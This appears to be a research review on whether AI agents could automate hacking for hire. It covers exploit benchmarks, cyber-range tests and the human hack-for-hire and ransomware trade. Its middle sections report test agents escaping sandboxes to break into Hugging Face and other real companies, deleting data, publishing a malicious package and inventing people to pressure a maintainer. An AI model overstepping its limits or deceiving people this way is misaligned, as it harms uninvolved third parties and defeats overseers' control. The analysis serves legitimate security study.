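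The same team then tried 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. The models received only material that an attacker could obtain or produce on the day of the patch, such as the unpatched and patched programs and Microsoft's short notice about the flaw. The researchers had already run standard tools that partly reconstruct the code and list the changed functions. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It was also the only model to produce full exploits, completing eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

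Microsoft had rated 14 of these 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14, and gained full control with one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. System owners who use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may be relying on an estimate of which flaws human experts would think worth the effort to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon with "no specialized expertise". The experiments support the claim about speed better than the claim about expertise. The agents worked alone once they started, using fairly simple tools, but specialists had selected the flaws, prepared the files and set up machines that reported each crash. Nobody tested whether a beginner could do the same. The claim about speed has limits too, because the eight Windows exploits covered fewer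 than half of the patches in the set and the eight Firefox exploits took longer than an afternoon.

Each exploit would have been only one part of an attack. The Windows flaws give more authority to someone who can already run programs on the computer, so an intruder would first need another way in. The Firefox exploits worked on one component run outside the full browser. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers also need time to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. This may partly explain why public records don't clearly show that the time between disclosure and attack has shortened.

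Anthropic's restricted model is not the only one that can build exploits from patches. Lbath and colleagues cite an October 2026 test by the research institute Epoch AI, in which GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out.

### An expert working with a model

On 17 November 2026 Calif, one of the firms behind the PHP findings, published a serious flaw in OpenJDK, the most widely used software for running Java programs. An attacker could use it to take control of some servers without a password. Oracle released a patch the same day. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) states that the researcher Quang Luong found the flaw in an hour and developed the first working exploit in two more. The AI usage cost less than $200.

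Otto (2026), in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, reports that Luong found the flaw with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and that Calif demonstrated a break-in against Keycloak, a widely used login system. Schwartz and Bar (2026), researchers at another security company, write in *CVE-2026-114938 OpenJDK RCE (Java4Shell)* that they also proved remote attacks feasible against ordinary Java applications.

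Luong is an expert who had been developing a phone exploit a few months earlier. The model had access to the public Java source code. Calif's staff first worked out general approaches and built software to apply them, then directed AI agents to build the early exploits using both. The agents built most of the later ones almost alone. Each application needed its own version of the exploit. Calif calls this combination of human and AI a "centaur hacker".

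The three hours and $200 leave out Luong's pay and years of training, as well as any unsuccessful searches in other software, which Calif would have had no reason to announce. A customer with $200 and no experience could not expect the same result, but the saving for an expert is large. If the agents can adapt an exploit to each new application, one skilled person can attack many more kinds of system than before.

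No attacks using the flaw were known when Otto's report appeared on the day of disclosure. Gal Elbaz of Oligo Security told Otto that attackers would still have to account for each target's hardware, settings and behaviour, but that these barriers were "clearly surmountable". Calif does not expect the AI to need a human partner for long. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) quotes one of Calif's researchers as putting the time left at "maybe three months, maybe three years", a range so wide that it is closer to a guess than a forecast. In the Firefox and Windows tests, though, Mythos Preview had already built exploits without human help once people had chosen the flaws and prepared the machines.

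## Carrying out a whole intrusion without a person

Exploiting a flaw is only one step in an intrusion. Someone who takes over a library's catalogue server may want the payroll records, which are stored on another machine that accepts connections only from the finance office. The attacker has to find out what else is on the network, work out which machines or accounts lead towards that office, and break into each in turn.

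### What an intrusion demands

An attacker starts without a map of the network and learns only a little about it from each machine. A password found in the first hour may open a system the attacker reaches in the tenth. An agent therefore has to keep track of what it has found and change its plan as it learns more.

An AI agent also has to recover from failure, because small risks add up over a long attack. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps and the agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the agent will finish about 19% of the time. If it can notice failures and retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it will finish about 92% of the time. Second attempts often fail for the same reason as the first, so the real gain would be smaller.

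The attacker also has to avoid detection throughout the intrusion. Many companies run software that flags unusual logins or data transfers, and some have staff who respond at any hour. Retrying helps an agent finish, but each attempt also gives defenders another chance to detect it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far agents get by themselves on cyber ranges, which are closed networks built for testing attacks safely. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

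Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of an attempt that size at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, far less than an expert would charge for 20 hours. Other models now do better at the task, and they may cost more.

In July 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, according to AISI findings in Anthropic's technical documentation for the model, quoted by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that earlier in the year Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An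 earlier version of Mythos Preview had never completed Cooling Tower, so a model can improve noticeably while keeping the same name.

Open-weight models trail the strongest US models but have started to complete whole intrusions in tests. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, and step 28.5 for the strongest US models.

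Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score 6 and 8, since chance could easily produce that difference. The gap between 8 and 1 is much harder to explain by chance. The scores also depend on the token limit. AISI thinks recent models would probably do better with more than 100 million tokens, and an attacker can set whatever limit their budget allows.

In other ways the range is easier to attack than a real network. The agent starts with access to the network, meets no defenders or security software, and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the goal, which a well-run company's network may not have. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's single success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access.

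The Last Ones therefore tests planning and recovery but not stealth. On a real network, nine failed attempts might alert the owner before the tenth succeeded. Detection would matter most to a hired hacker, who cannot move on to an easier victim. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

There is less public evidence about stronger defences. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that this makes Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" category of the company's own risk framework. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on 226 challenges that use real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*,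 it solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed more than three-fifths of the challenges, so OpenAI's description is better read as an account of what the model can sometimes do than as a promise that it will succeed against a given company.

### Time horizons for security tasks

Researchers also compare models by their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. They measure length by how long a skilled person would need, so a model with a one-hour horizon may itself take much more or less than an hour. AISI mostly reports a stricter version, which requires an 80% success rate. It tests models on security tasks of many different lengths and estimates the length at which their success rate would fall to 80%.

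AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 the institute estimated that horizons on its security tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. At that rate, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about an hour and a half in a year.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, and AISI could no longer measure them properly. AISI's longest security task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks were too short to show where it would begin to fail. When AISI removed the token limit, success rates became too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The human completion times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only just over a third of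 the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

METR, a non-profit research group, separately measures horizons on general programming tasks. AISI calculates from METR's results that these horizons doubled about every 4.2 months from late 2024, again at 80% reliability. The two rates are similar, but a model's horizon on programming tasks is not a measure of how long an intrusion it could carry out.

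Even a security horizon is a poor guide to whether an AI system can carry out a whole intrusion. Most of AISI's shorter tasks involve finding and exploiting a weakness in a small, self-contained setup. Mythos Preview solved all of the longest of these tasks, but it failed 4 of 10 attempts at the range The Last Ones, even with 40 times as many tokens. The range is longer, which explains some of the difference. The rest probably comes from having to connect many steps, each of which depends on what the agent found earlier.

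### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In 2026 several models attacked real companies while the models' developers or outside testers were measuring their skills. Nobody had asked for these attacks, whereas criminals and states have directed others.

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws on which Mythos Preview had scored 17%. In July OpenAI was running it on several models, with the usual safeguards reduced and no direct access to the internet. The agents had to write exploits inside an isolated test environment. Some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that almost all the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among these.

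The agents got out of the test environment and looked for the answers elsewhere. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Using leaked login details and flaws that nobody had reported, they ran programs on dozens of its servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, so the break-in did not improve their results.

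Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an unknown AI system, with more than 17,000 recorded actions. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later counted about 700 agents that had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore doesn't cover the following days, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

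Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the exposed credentials. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) says the models also got into four accounts on four other services.

This is the strongest public evidence that AI agents can complete an intrusion against a real technology company. The agents planned over several days, recovered from failures and, OpenAI notes, found new ways in without seeing the source code, which most exploit benchmarks provide. But the attack is poor evidence that such an intrusion is cheap. Hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI says those mainly responsible used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". Hugging Face was also an unusually exposed target, because its business requires it to process files that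 strangers upload.

### Four cases involving Claude

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. It found three incidents and later a fourth. In each, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's machine. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The instructions set no limits on where it could look.

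| Model | What it did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon the task | Unauthorised access; Anthropic has notified those affected |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
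| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository | Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access; the model stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

In each run, a single agent worked actively for between 10 and 34 hours. The methods were mostly simple. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions weak passwords and services that required no login, and says that Claude used no complex flaws in the first three cases. These cases therefore add little to the evidence about exploit writing, but they are better evidence of persistence. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish anything, and it kept trying after several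 failures until it managed to register one.

Anthropic identified all four incidents from its own records, and METR has agreed to investigate them independently. Anthropic tried to contact the victims of the first three and reached two of the companies, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. The repository's security systems, however, removed the Mythos 5 package after about an hour.

Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation, but it later revised that view (Anthropic, 2026). Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of that case with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model usually carried on and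 stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

### The UK institute's own case, and Meta and Google

AISI had a similar problem in its own tests. In late July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. The agents' instructions were to solve the range and did not forbid contacting outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

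AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people or organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and shut down all the runs within an hour.

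AISI found no resulting real-world harm. GitHub, the site that hosts the project, confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules. The attempt to deceive the maintainer matters for hacking for hire because many real break-ins begin with a deceived employee, and the ranges contain nobody to deceive. However, the attempt failed, and a few tries by one model are not enough to estimate how often such deception would work.

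Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

### From a test accident to a hired attack

These incidents prove that current agents can sometimes complete real intrusions without human direction, but they do not show how often an agent would succeed against a target that somebody else had chosen. Nobody can calculate a success rate from them either. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, but the agents in most of them never attacked a real system, so that total cannot be the denominator. The developers also looked for intrusions that had succeeded or done something alarming, so unsuccessful attacks are probably under-represented.

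These incidents also give mixed evidence on whether agents can avoid detection. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the OpenAI agents, but only after they had spread through several parts of its systems. OpenAI took until 19 July to notice what agents were doing inside its own network. The two companies that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. None of these models had been told to stay hidden, so an agent that a criminal told to be careful might do better, though it might also take longer and complete fewer attacks.

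Safeguards affect whether an ordinary customer can buy this ability. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic says the filters on a publicly available Claude model would have blocked its first three incidents. These results come from the companies themselves, and they concern agents that went beyond their task, not users trying to get around the safeguards. In the Kimi K3 tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

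A hired hacker would also need an agent that keeps going when it knows the target is real. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so in about 30%. Mythos 5.1 does at least as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal security tests, so its lower rate probably reflects less willingness rather than less skill. In September, however, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models, again in simulations.

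In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, argues that the Hugging Face case was more a failure of containment than a new kind of attacker, and that the security basics of the past thirty years still decide the outcome. The second point fits the Claude cases well, because better passwords and login checks would have stopped much of what the models did. It fits Hugging Face less well, since good passwords do not protect a company from unreported flaws. An agent that escaped by accident also still had the skills to break in, and those skills would be just as useful to someone who released it on purpose.

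None of the models turned its access into money. Mythos 5 came closest when it tried to use payment credentials and look for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, but it failed. A hired hacker would not need to make money from the access itself but would still have to deliver the particular mailbox or file the client wanted.

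## How hacking is bought and sold without AI

Customers were buying break-ins long before AI agents existed. The trade consists of four businesses, which sell different things to different people.

| Business | Who buys | What the buyer gets | How the seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking for hire | Private investigators, companies, law firms, people in personal disputes | The password or contents of a chosen account | A fee per account, or a retainer |
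| Exploit broking | Mainly governments and the companies that sell them spyware | A working exploit for a zero-day | A high price from very few buyers |
| Access broking | Ransomware groups and other criminals | A way into a company's network | A sale price, a share of any ransom, or both |
| Ransomware rental | Criminals called affiliates, who carry out the attacks | Software that locks a victim's data | A share of each ransom |

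Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* (2022) distinguishes hired hackers, who carry out the attack themselves, from spyware companies, which generally sell a tool for the customer to operate.

### Hiring hackers to attack invented people

At the cheap end of the trade, sellers advertise online that they will break into anyone's email for a few hundred dollars. For *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues tried to hire 27 of these services to break into the Gmail accounts of 34 invented people. Each person had a mailbox full of plausible old messages, a website, and a friend or colleague whom an attacker could impersonate. Each account had two-factor authentication, so logging in required a code from the owner's phone as well as the password. Google had agreed to the experiment and recorded what the attackers did.

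Most of the services were useless. Ten never replied, and nine refused the job, though some of them still advertised it. Three were apparently frauds. One displayed a progress bar, said it had found the password and asked for money to decrypt it, although nobody had tried to log in to the account.

The other five services did attack. Three got into mailboxes, at final prices of $307 to $460. A fourth supplied a password for $100, charged extra to get past the phone code, and then stopped replying. The fifth emailed a remote-control program, which went to the spam folder and did not work.

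Apart from that program, every attack relied on phishing, or sending messages that trick people into giving away their passwords. The attackers disguised the messages as security warnings from Google, letters from a bank or government office, or pictures from the victim's friend. They sent each victim about ten messages over up to 25 days. A link led to a fake Google login page that prompted the victim for the password and usually the phone code. None of the attackers guessed passwords or attacked the victims' websites, and none of the break-ins depended on a flaw in Gmail.

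Software already did part of this work. The three services that got in used identical automatic tools to test passwords and copy the mailbox. People still had to bargain with the buyer, choose the messages and change their approach when the phone code stopped them. Most of them did no research on the victim, and several asked the buyer for details that were on the victim's own website.

The researchers played gullible victims, clicking on links and usually typing in the codes, so the experiment does not show how often real people fall for such messages. Google therefore searched its records for the same login tool and found that the three services had targeted 372 accounts in seven months of 2018. They produced a valid phone code for only 34% of accounts, despite trying each account a median of seven times. The count leaves out people who never typed in their password, so the actual success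 rate was probably lower.

Better defences also raised prices. One service charged $123 to break into a Gmail account in 2017 and $384 in October 2018. Another more than doubled its quote when it discovered that the account used two-factor authentication. The same sellers asked only $54 to $77 for an account with the Russian provider Mail.ru.

Mirian and colleagues concluded that the market was small and "far from mature". Ordinary phishing, which criminals aim at anyone who might respond, affected more than 12 million people a year at the time. The conclusion is now old, and the researchers warn that the market for Russian email accounts might look quite different. But the study is still a useful baseline because it records what customers received, not just what sellers promised.

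### The Indian firms

Clients with more money have used firms in India that employ hackers as office staff. The best-known early firm, Appin, began as a training company. By 2010 one of its divisions was hacking for governments and businesses, according to former employees and others who spoke to Reuters. Reuters' *How An Indian Startup Hacked The World* (2023) describes a dashboard resembling an online shop where customers could already order hacks, though people did the hacking.

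Several of Appin's staff left around 2012 and founded similar companies. One of them, Sumit Gupta, registered BellTroX in 2013. Former employees compared its office to a call centre and said cameras were pointed at their keyboards. Reuters' *How mercenary hackers sway litigation battles* (2022) draws on a database of more than 80,000 emails that Indian hackers sent to 13,000 targets between 2013 and 2020. Google, LinkedIn and the security company Mandiant linked the emails to BellTroX, Appin and another firm, CyberRoot. Gupta has denied wrongdoing, and so has Appin's co-founder, through a lawyer.

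Many of the clients apparently wanted an advantage in court. Reuters identified 35 legal cases in which the hackers had tried to get documents from one side or the other, and found about 1,000 lawyers among the targets. Emails stolen from at least 11 groups of victims appeared in public or as evidence. CyberRoot's targets were more varied. Meta, quoted in Lawfare, found that they included cosmetic surgeons in Australia, mining companies in New Zealand and members of the clergy.

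The hackers again relied mainly on phishing. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, spent years tracing an operation it linked to BellTroX. Citizen Lab's *Dark Basin* (2020) reports nearly 28,000 web links leading to pages designed to steal passwords. Many of the targets were campaigning to hold the oil company Exxon Mobil responsible for climate change. Some received fake news alerts about Exxon or messages that seemed to come from colleagues.

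Other messages were much cruder. Beaumont (2026), in *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked*, describes an email to the campaigner Kert Davies, apparently from Facebook, that read "Kert, you have 5 poke." Davies clicked on some of the links in this and similar messages before he became suspicious.

The better messages required information as well as writing skill. The hackers knew who worked with whom and who had informal authority over whom, some of which would have been hard to learn from public sources. Citizen Lab concluded that clients had probably told the hackers whom to attack and what kind of message might work. A hired hacker with good information from a client therefore has an advantage over a criminal who starts with only an email address.

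Hired hackers sometimes use software flaws. Google found that they exploit known ones when they get the chance, and SecurityWeek reports that Appin used private exploit services and bought malware from freelancers. US prosecutors also accuse a contractor named Xu of breaking into a law firm's network and searching its mailboxes for the Chinese government. The US Department of Justice describes a network of private Chinese companies that look for vulnerable computers, exploit them and then sell the Chinese government whatever is useful. Those contractors often choose victims because they are vulnerable, but a hacker hired to open one lawyer's mailbox usually finds it easier to deceive the lawyer than to find a flaw in the email service.

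An AI system's skill at writing exploits is therefore a poor guide to how well it could replace these firms. The ability to write a believable message, keep trying for weeks and respond when the victim hesitates would often be more useful.

### Prices, middlemen and trust

BellTroX charged from a few thousand dollars per account to $20,000 for a priority target, according to a former executive. The German detective Matthias Willenbrink told Reuters that he had paid Appin about $3,000 in 2012 and received the target's communications within three days. Some BellTroX workers earned as little as 25,000 rupees a month, then about $370, so a $3,000 fee would have covered eight months of one worker's pay.

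The comparison exaggerates the profit, because the fee also covered managers, equipment and failed attempts. Still, it suggests that the labour of sending phishing emails was a fairly small part of the price. Clients could have found much cheaper sellers online, but they would have risked being cheated or exposed, and they could not have sued a hacker who failed to deliver. The former executive, Chirag Goyal, told Reuters that in this industry "genuine work comes only from recommendations", and that much of BellTroX's income came from repeat customers.

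Private investigators often recommended the hackers. In 2013 an American company's security director hired the detective Nathan Moser for $10,000 a month, and Moser brought in Gupta to break into the email of a competitor's executives. The director and Moser later pleaded guilty to computer crimes. Using an investigator also hides the client. Reuters could see whom the hackers had attacked, but usually not who had paid them or whether the attack had worked.

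A middleman can earn far more than the hackers. Clients paid the Israeli investigator Aviram Azari more than $4.8 million over nearly five years for what he called intelligence projects, according to the US Department of Justice's *Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison* (2023). Azari paid several hacking groups, including one in India, and received lists showing their progress against each victim. Deibert, who directs Citizen Lab, identifies the Indian hackers as BellTroX in *Jail Time for Private Detective* and notes that one of Azari's clients was Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020.

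The cheap services handle trust differently. Of the five that attacked the invented victims, four offered to work through a "guarantor", who holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. The three that got into accounts also had verified profiles, meaning a forum's moderators had vetted them. Most sellers asked for no money in advance, and those that attacked and failed didn't ask for payment. These arrangements take time and cost money, but without them a buyer can't tell a competent hacker from a fraud. An automated service would still need some way to reassure buyers, however little each attack cost to run.

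### Prosecutions since 2023

Azari's 80-month sentence did not reveal who had ordered the attacks on the climate campaigners, but a second case may. *Private eye accused of hacking American climate activists loses UK extradition fight* (Copley and Newlove, 2025) reports that US prosecutors accuse another Israeli investigator, Amit Forlit, of running a hacking operation for a Washington lobbying firm that worked for a Texas oil and gas company. The alleged operation extended to Russia, India and Dubai, according to a news account summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Suspect in Hacking of Climate Activists Is Extradited to New York*. Britain extradited Forlit in spring 2026. *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial* (Clark, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty and that his lawyers have said Exxon was involved in a plan to steal information. Exxon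 has denied any part in hacking.

Prosecutors have had more success against middlemen than against the Indian firms. The US charged Gupta in 2015 but had not caught him by 2022. In September 2026 three members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to blacklist BellTroX, CyberRoot and the former Appin, which would cut the firms off from US software and cloud services (Reuters, *US lawmakers call on American government to blacklist three Indian hack-for-hire firms*, 2026). They also accused the firms of using lawsuits to censor American journalists (Citizen Lab, *Group of Bipartisan Lawmakers Ask US Government to Ban Several Hack-for-Hire Firms*, 2026). Reuters had to take its Appin investigation offline for months until a New Delhi court lifted an order against it (Reuters, 2024).

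Closing a hacking firm does little to reduce the number of people who know how to do the work. Google traced former employees of Appin and BellTroX to a new company that openly advertised corporate espionage. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the global hack-for-hire industry* (2022) described undercover interviews with Indian hackers, one of whom claimed to have broken into more than 500 accounts, mostly for corporate intelligence companies. The hacker had reason to exaggerate to a possible customer, but the claim is consistent with an industry that survived the exposure of its largest firms.

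### Exploits, network access and ransomware

Phishing works less well against a careful person's phone, and governments pay brokers for exploits that don't require the owner to make a mistake. In September 2019 one broker publicly offered researchers up to $2.5 million for a set of exploits that could take over an Android phone without the owner doing anything. This product was unusually difficult to develop, and the offer doesn't prove that anyone was paid that much. The supply is small because few people can develop such exploits. Brokers also can't sell an exploit as freely as ordinary software, because each additional user makes it more likely to be discovered, and a patch can then make it worthless.

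Access to an ordinary company's network is much cheaper. The security company KELA examined more than 1,000 offers from the year to June 2021 and found a median price of $1,000. A few networks cost far more than the rest, which raised the average to $5,400. These prices are for networks that turned out to be easy to enter, not for companies chosen by a client.

Aleksei Volkov, a Russian in his twenties, was one such broker. He found flaws in companies' systems, worked out how to get in and sold the access to ransomware groups, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* (2026). His buyers then locked the victims' data and demanded ransoms, sometimes of tens of millions of dollars. Volkov also received a share of the ransoms, which gave him a reason to supply access that worked. The attacks caused over $9 million in losses,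 and a US court sentenced him to 81 months in prison.

Ransomware groups divide the work again. The operators write the software and usually run a website where they threaten to publish stolen data, while affiliates break into companies and use the software there. For example, the operators of Nefilim let an affiliate, Artem Stryzhak, use their software in return for 20% of his ransoms (US Department of Justice, *Ukrainian National Extradited from Spain to Face Conspiracy to Use Ransomware Charge*, 2025). In October 2026 he received a 70-month sentence for attacks with Nefilim and another kind of ransomware, Hive (Waqas, *Ukrainian Nefilim and Hive Affiliate Artem Stryzhak Jailed for 70 Months*, 2026).

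Collecting a ransom takes people too. *Ransomware negotiator jailed for 70 months after he just helped infect victims* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a negotiator who was supposed to represent victims but secretly worked with the BlackCat ransomware group.

Stryzhak kept 80% of each ransom and covered the cost of getting into the victim's network from that share. The operators' software could lock the data of any number of companies, but somebody had to break into each one separately, and the affiliate who arranged the break-in took most of the money.

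## The argument that automation would make hacking a commodity

People who expect hacking for hire to be automated think AI agents will take over the work of affiliates and hired hackers and make break-ins a commodity. A commodity is a standard product that many interchangeable sellers offer, so buyers choose mainly by price.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

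1. Skilled labour is the scarce and expensive part of hacking.
2. AI agents can do most of that work.
3. An agent needs only software and computing power, so anyone who has one can cheaply run many copies.
4. Many sellers can therefore offer the same service, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing.
5. At that price, people who could never afford a hacker become customers, and victims who were never worth the effort become worth attacking.

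Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier set out much of this argument in an October 2025 essay, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They write that AI can "turn rare expertise into commodity capabilities" by reducing the skill, cost and time that attacks require. In their view, an agent is useful to an attacker if it does better than people on any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and they expect agents eventually to do better on all four.

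Adkins, Evron and Schneier call their account of the future speculation and acknowledge that AI attacks may not develop as they fear. They write mainly about what agents can do and how cheaply, and say little about sellers, prices or customers. Their essay therefore better supports the claim that agents can make hacking cheap than the claim that hacking will become a commodity.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, write that defenders have relied for more than a decade on the shortage of skilled attackers. An attacker could spend months on one valuable company or run a crude tool against thousands, but could not afford to target every company carefully. If agents make each attempt cheap enough, the attacker can fail nearly every time and still profit.

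*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) models the value of an attack as the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals concentrate on popular software. Cheaper exploits would remove much of the protection that obscure programs get from having few users.

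Carlini and colleagues also expect AI to adapt attacks to each victim, which used to take too much human effort. They tested this by having language models search half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. One model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its findings were correct. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct. The cheapest models cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. The researchers concede that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expect falling prices to change that.

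### What a successful break-in costs

Whether cheaper computing makes break-ins cheap depends on what else the attacker has to pay for. A simple formula separates the costs:

*cost per success = (computing + human time for one attempt) ÷ success rate + cost of turning access into money*

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost of a success, including the failed attempts. If one attempt in ten works, each success costs as much as ten attempts on average.

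Suppose a criminal spends $100 on computing and $100 on human time per attempt, succeeds once in ten attempts, and then spends $1,000 to collect the money. These numbers are invented. Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Change | Computing per attempt | Human time per attempt | Success rate | Getting paid | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $100 | 10% | $1,000 | $3,000 |
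| Computing becomes ten times cheaper | $10 | $100 | 10% | $1,000 | $2,100 |
| Agents do nine-tenths of the human work | $10 | $10 | 10% | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| The success rate doubles | $10 | $10 | 20% | $1,000 | $1,100 |

Cheaper computing alone cuts the total cost by less than a third, because human time still costs $1,000 per success. Once agents do most of the human work, collecting the money becomes by far the largest expense. In the last row, free computing would save the criminal only another $50.

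A hired hacker would spend less on getting paid than a ransomware gang. If delivering a mailbox and collecting the fee cost $200 instead of $1,000, automation would cut the total for the same four rows from $2,200 to $300. In theory, automation would cut a hired hacker's costs by more than a ransomware gang's.

This argument depends on a high success rate, because a hired hacker can't switch to an easier victim after a failure. A seller who charges only for results would also need to earn enough from successful jobs to cover the cost of failed ones.

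### Published estimates of the cost per flaw

Several teams have published what it cost them to find flaws, which is only one part of a hacking attempt. Their figures range from about $16 to several thousand dollars per flaw, largely because they count different things.

The low figure comes from *Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its system has cheap models read every file and suggest possible memory errors, then has a stronger model try to prove the most promising ones. It reports a flaw only if it can produce an input that sets off an automatic memory check. The system found 19 new flaws in seven projects that fuzzers had tested for years, at a total cost of about $300, without using any restricted model. That price doesn't include turning the flaws into working exploits.

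DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a figure for the AI Cyber Challenge that looks almost as low, about $152 per successful task. DARPA has compared this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. However, a successful task could be a patch, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 and found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones, or about $5,000 per distinct flaw. Language models accounted for $82,000 of the spending, so free models would have reduced the total by less than a quarter.

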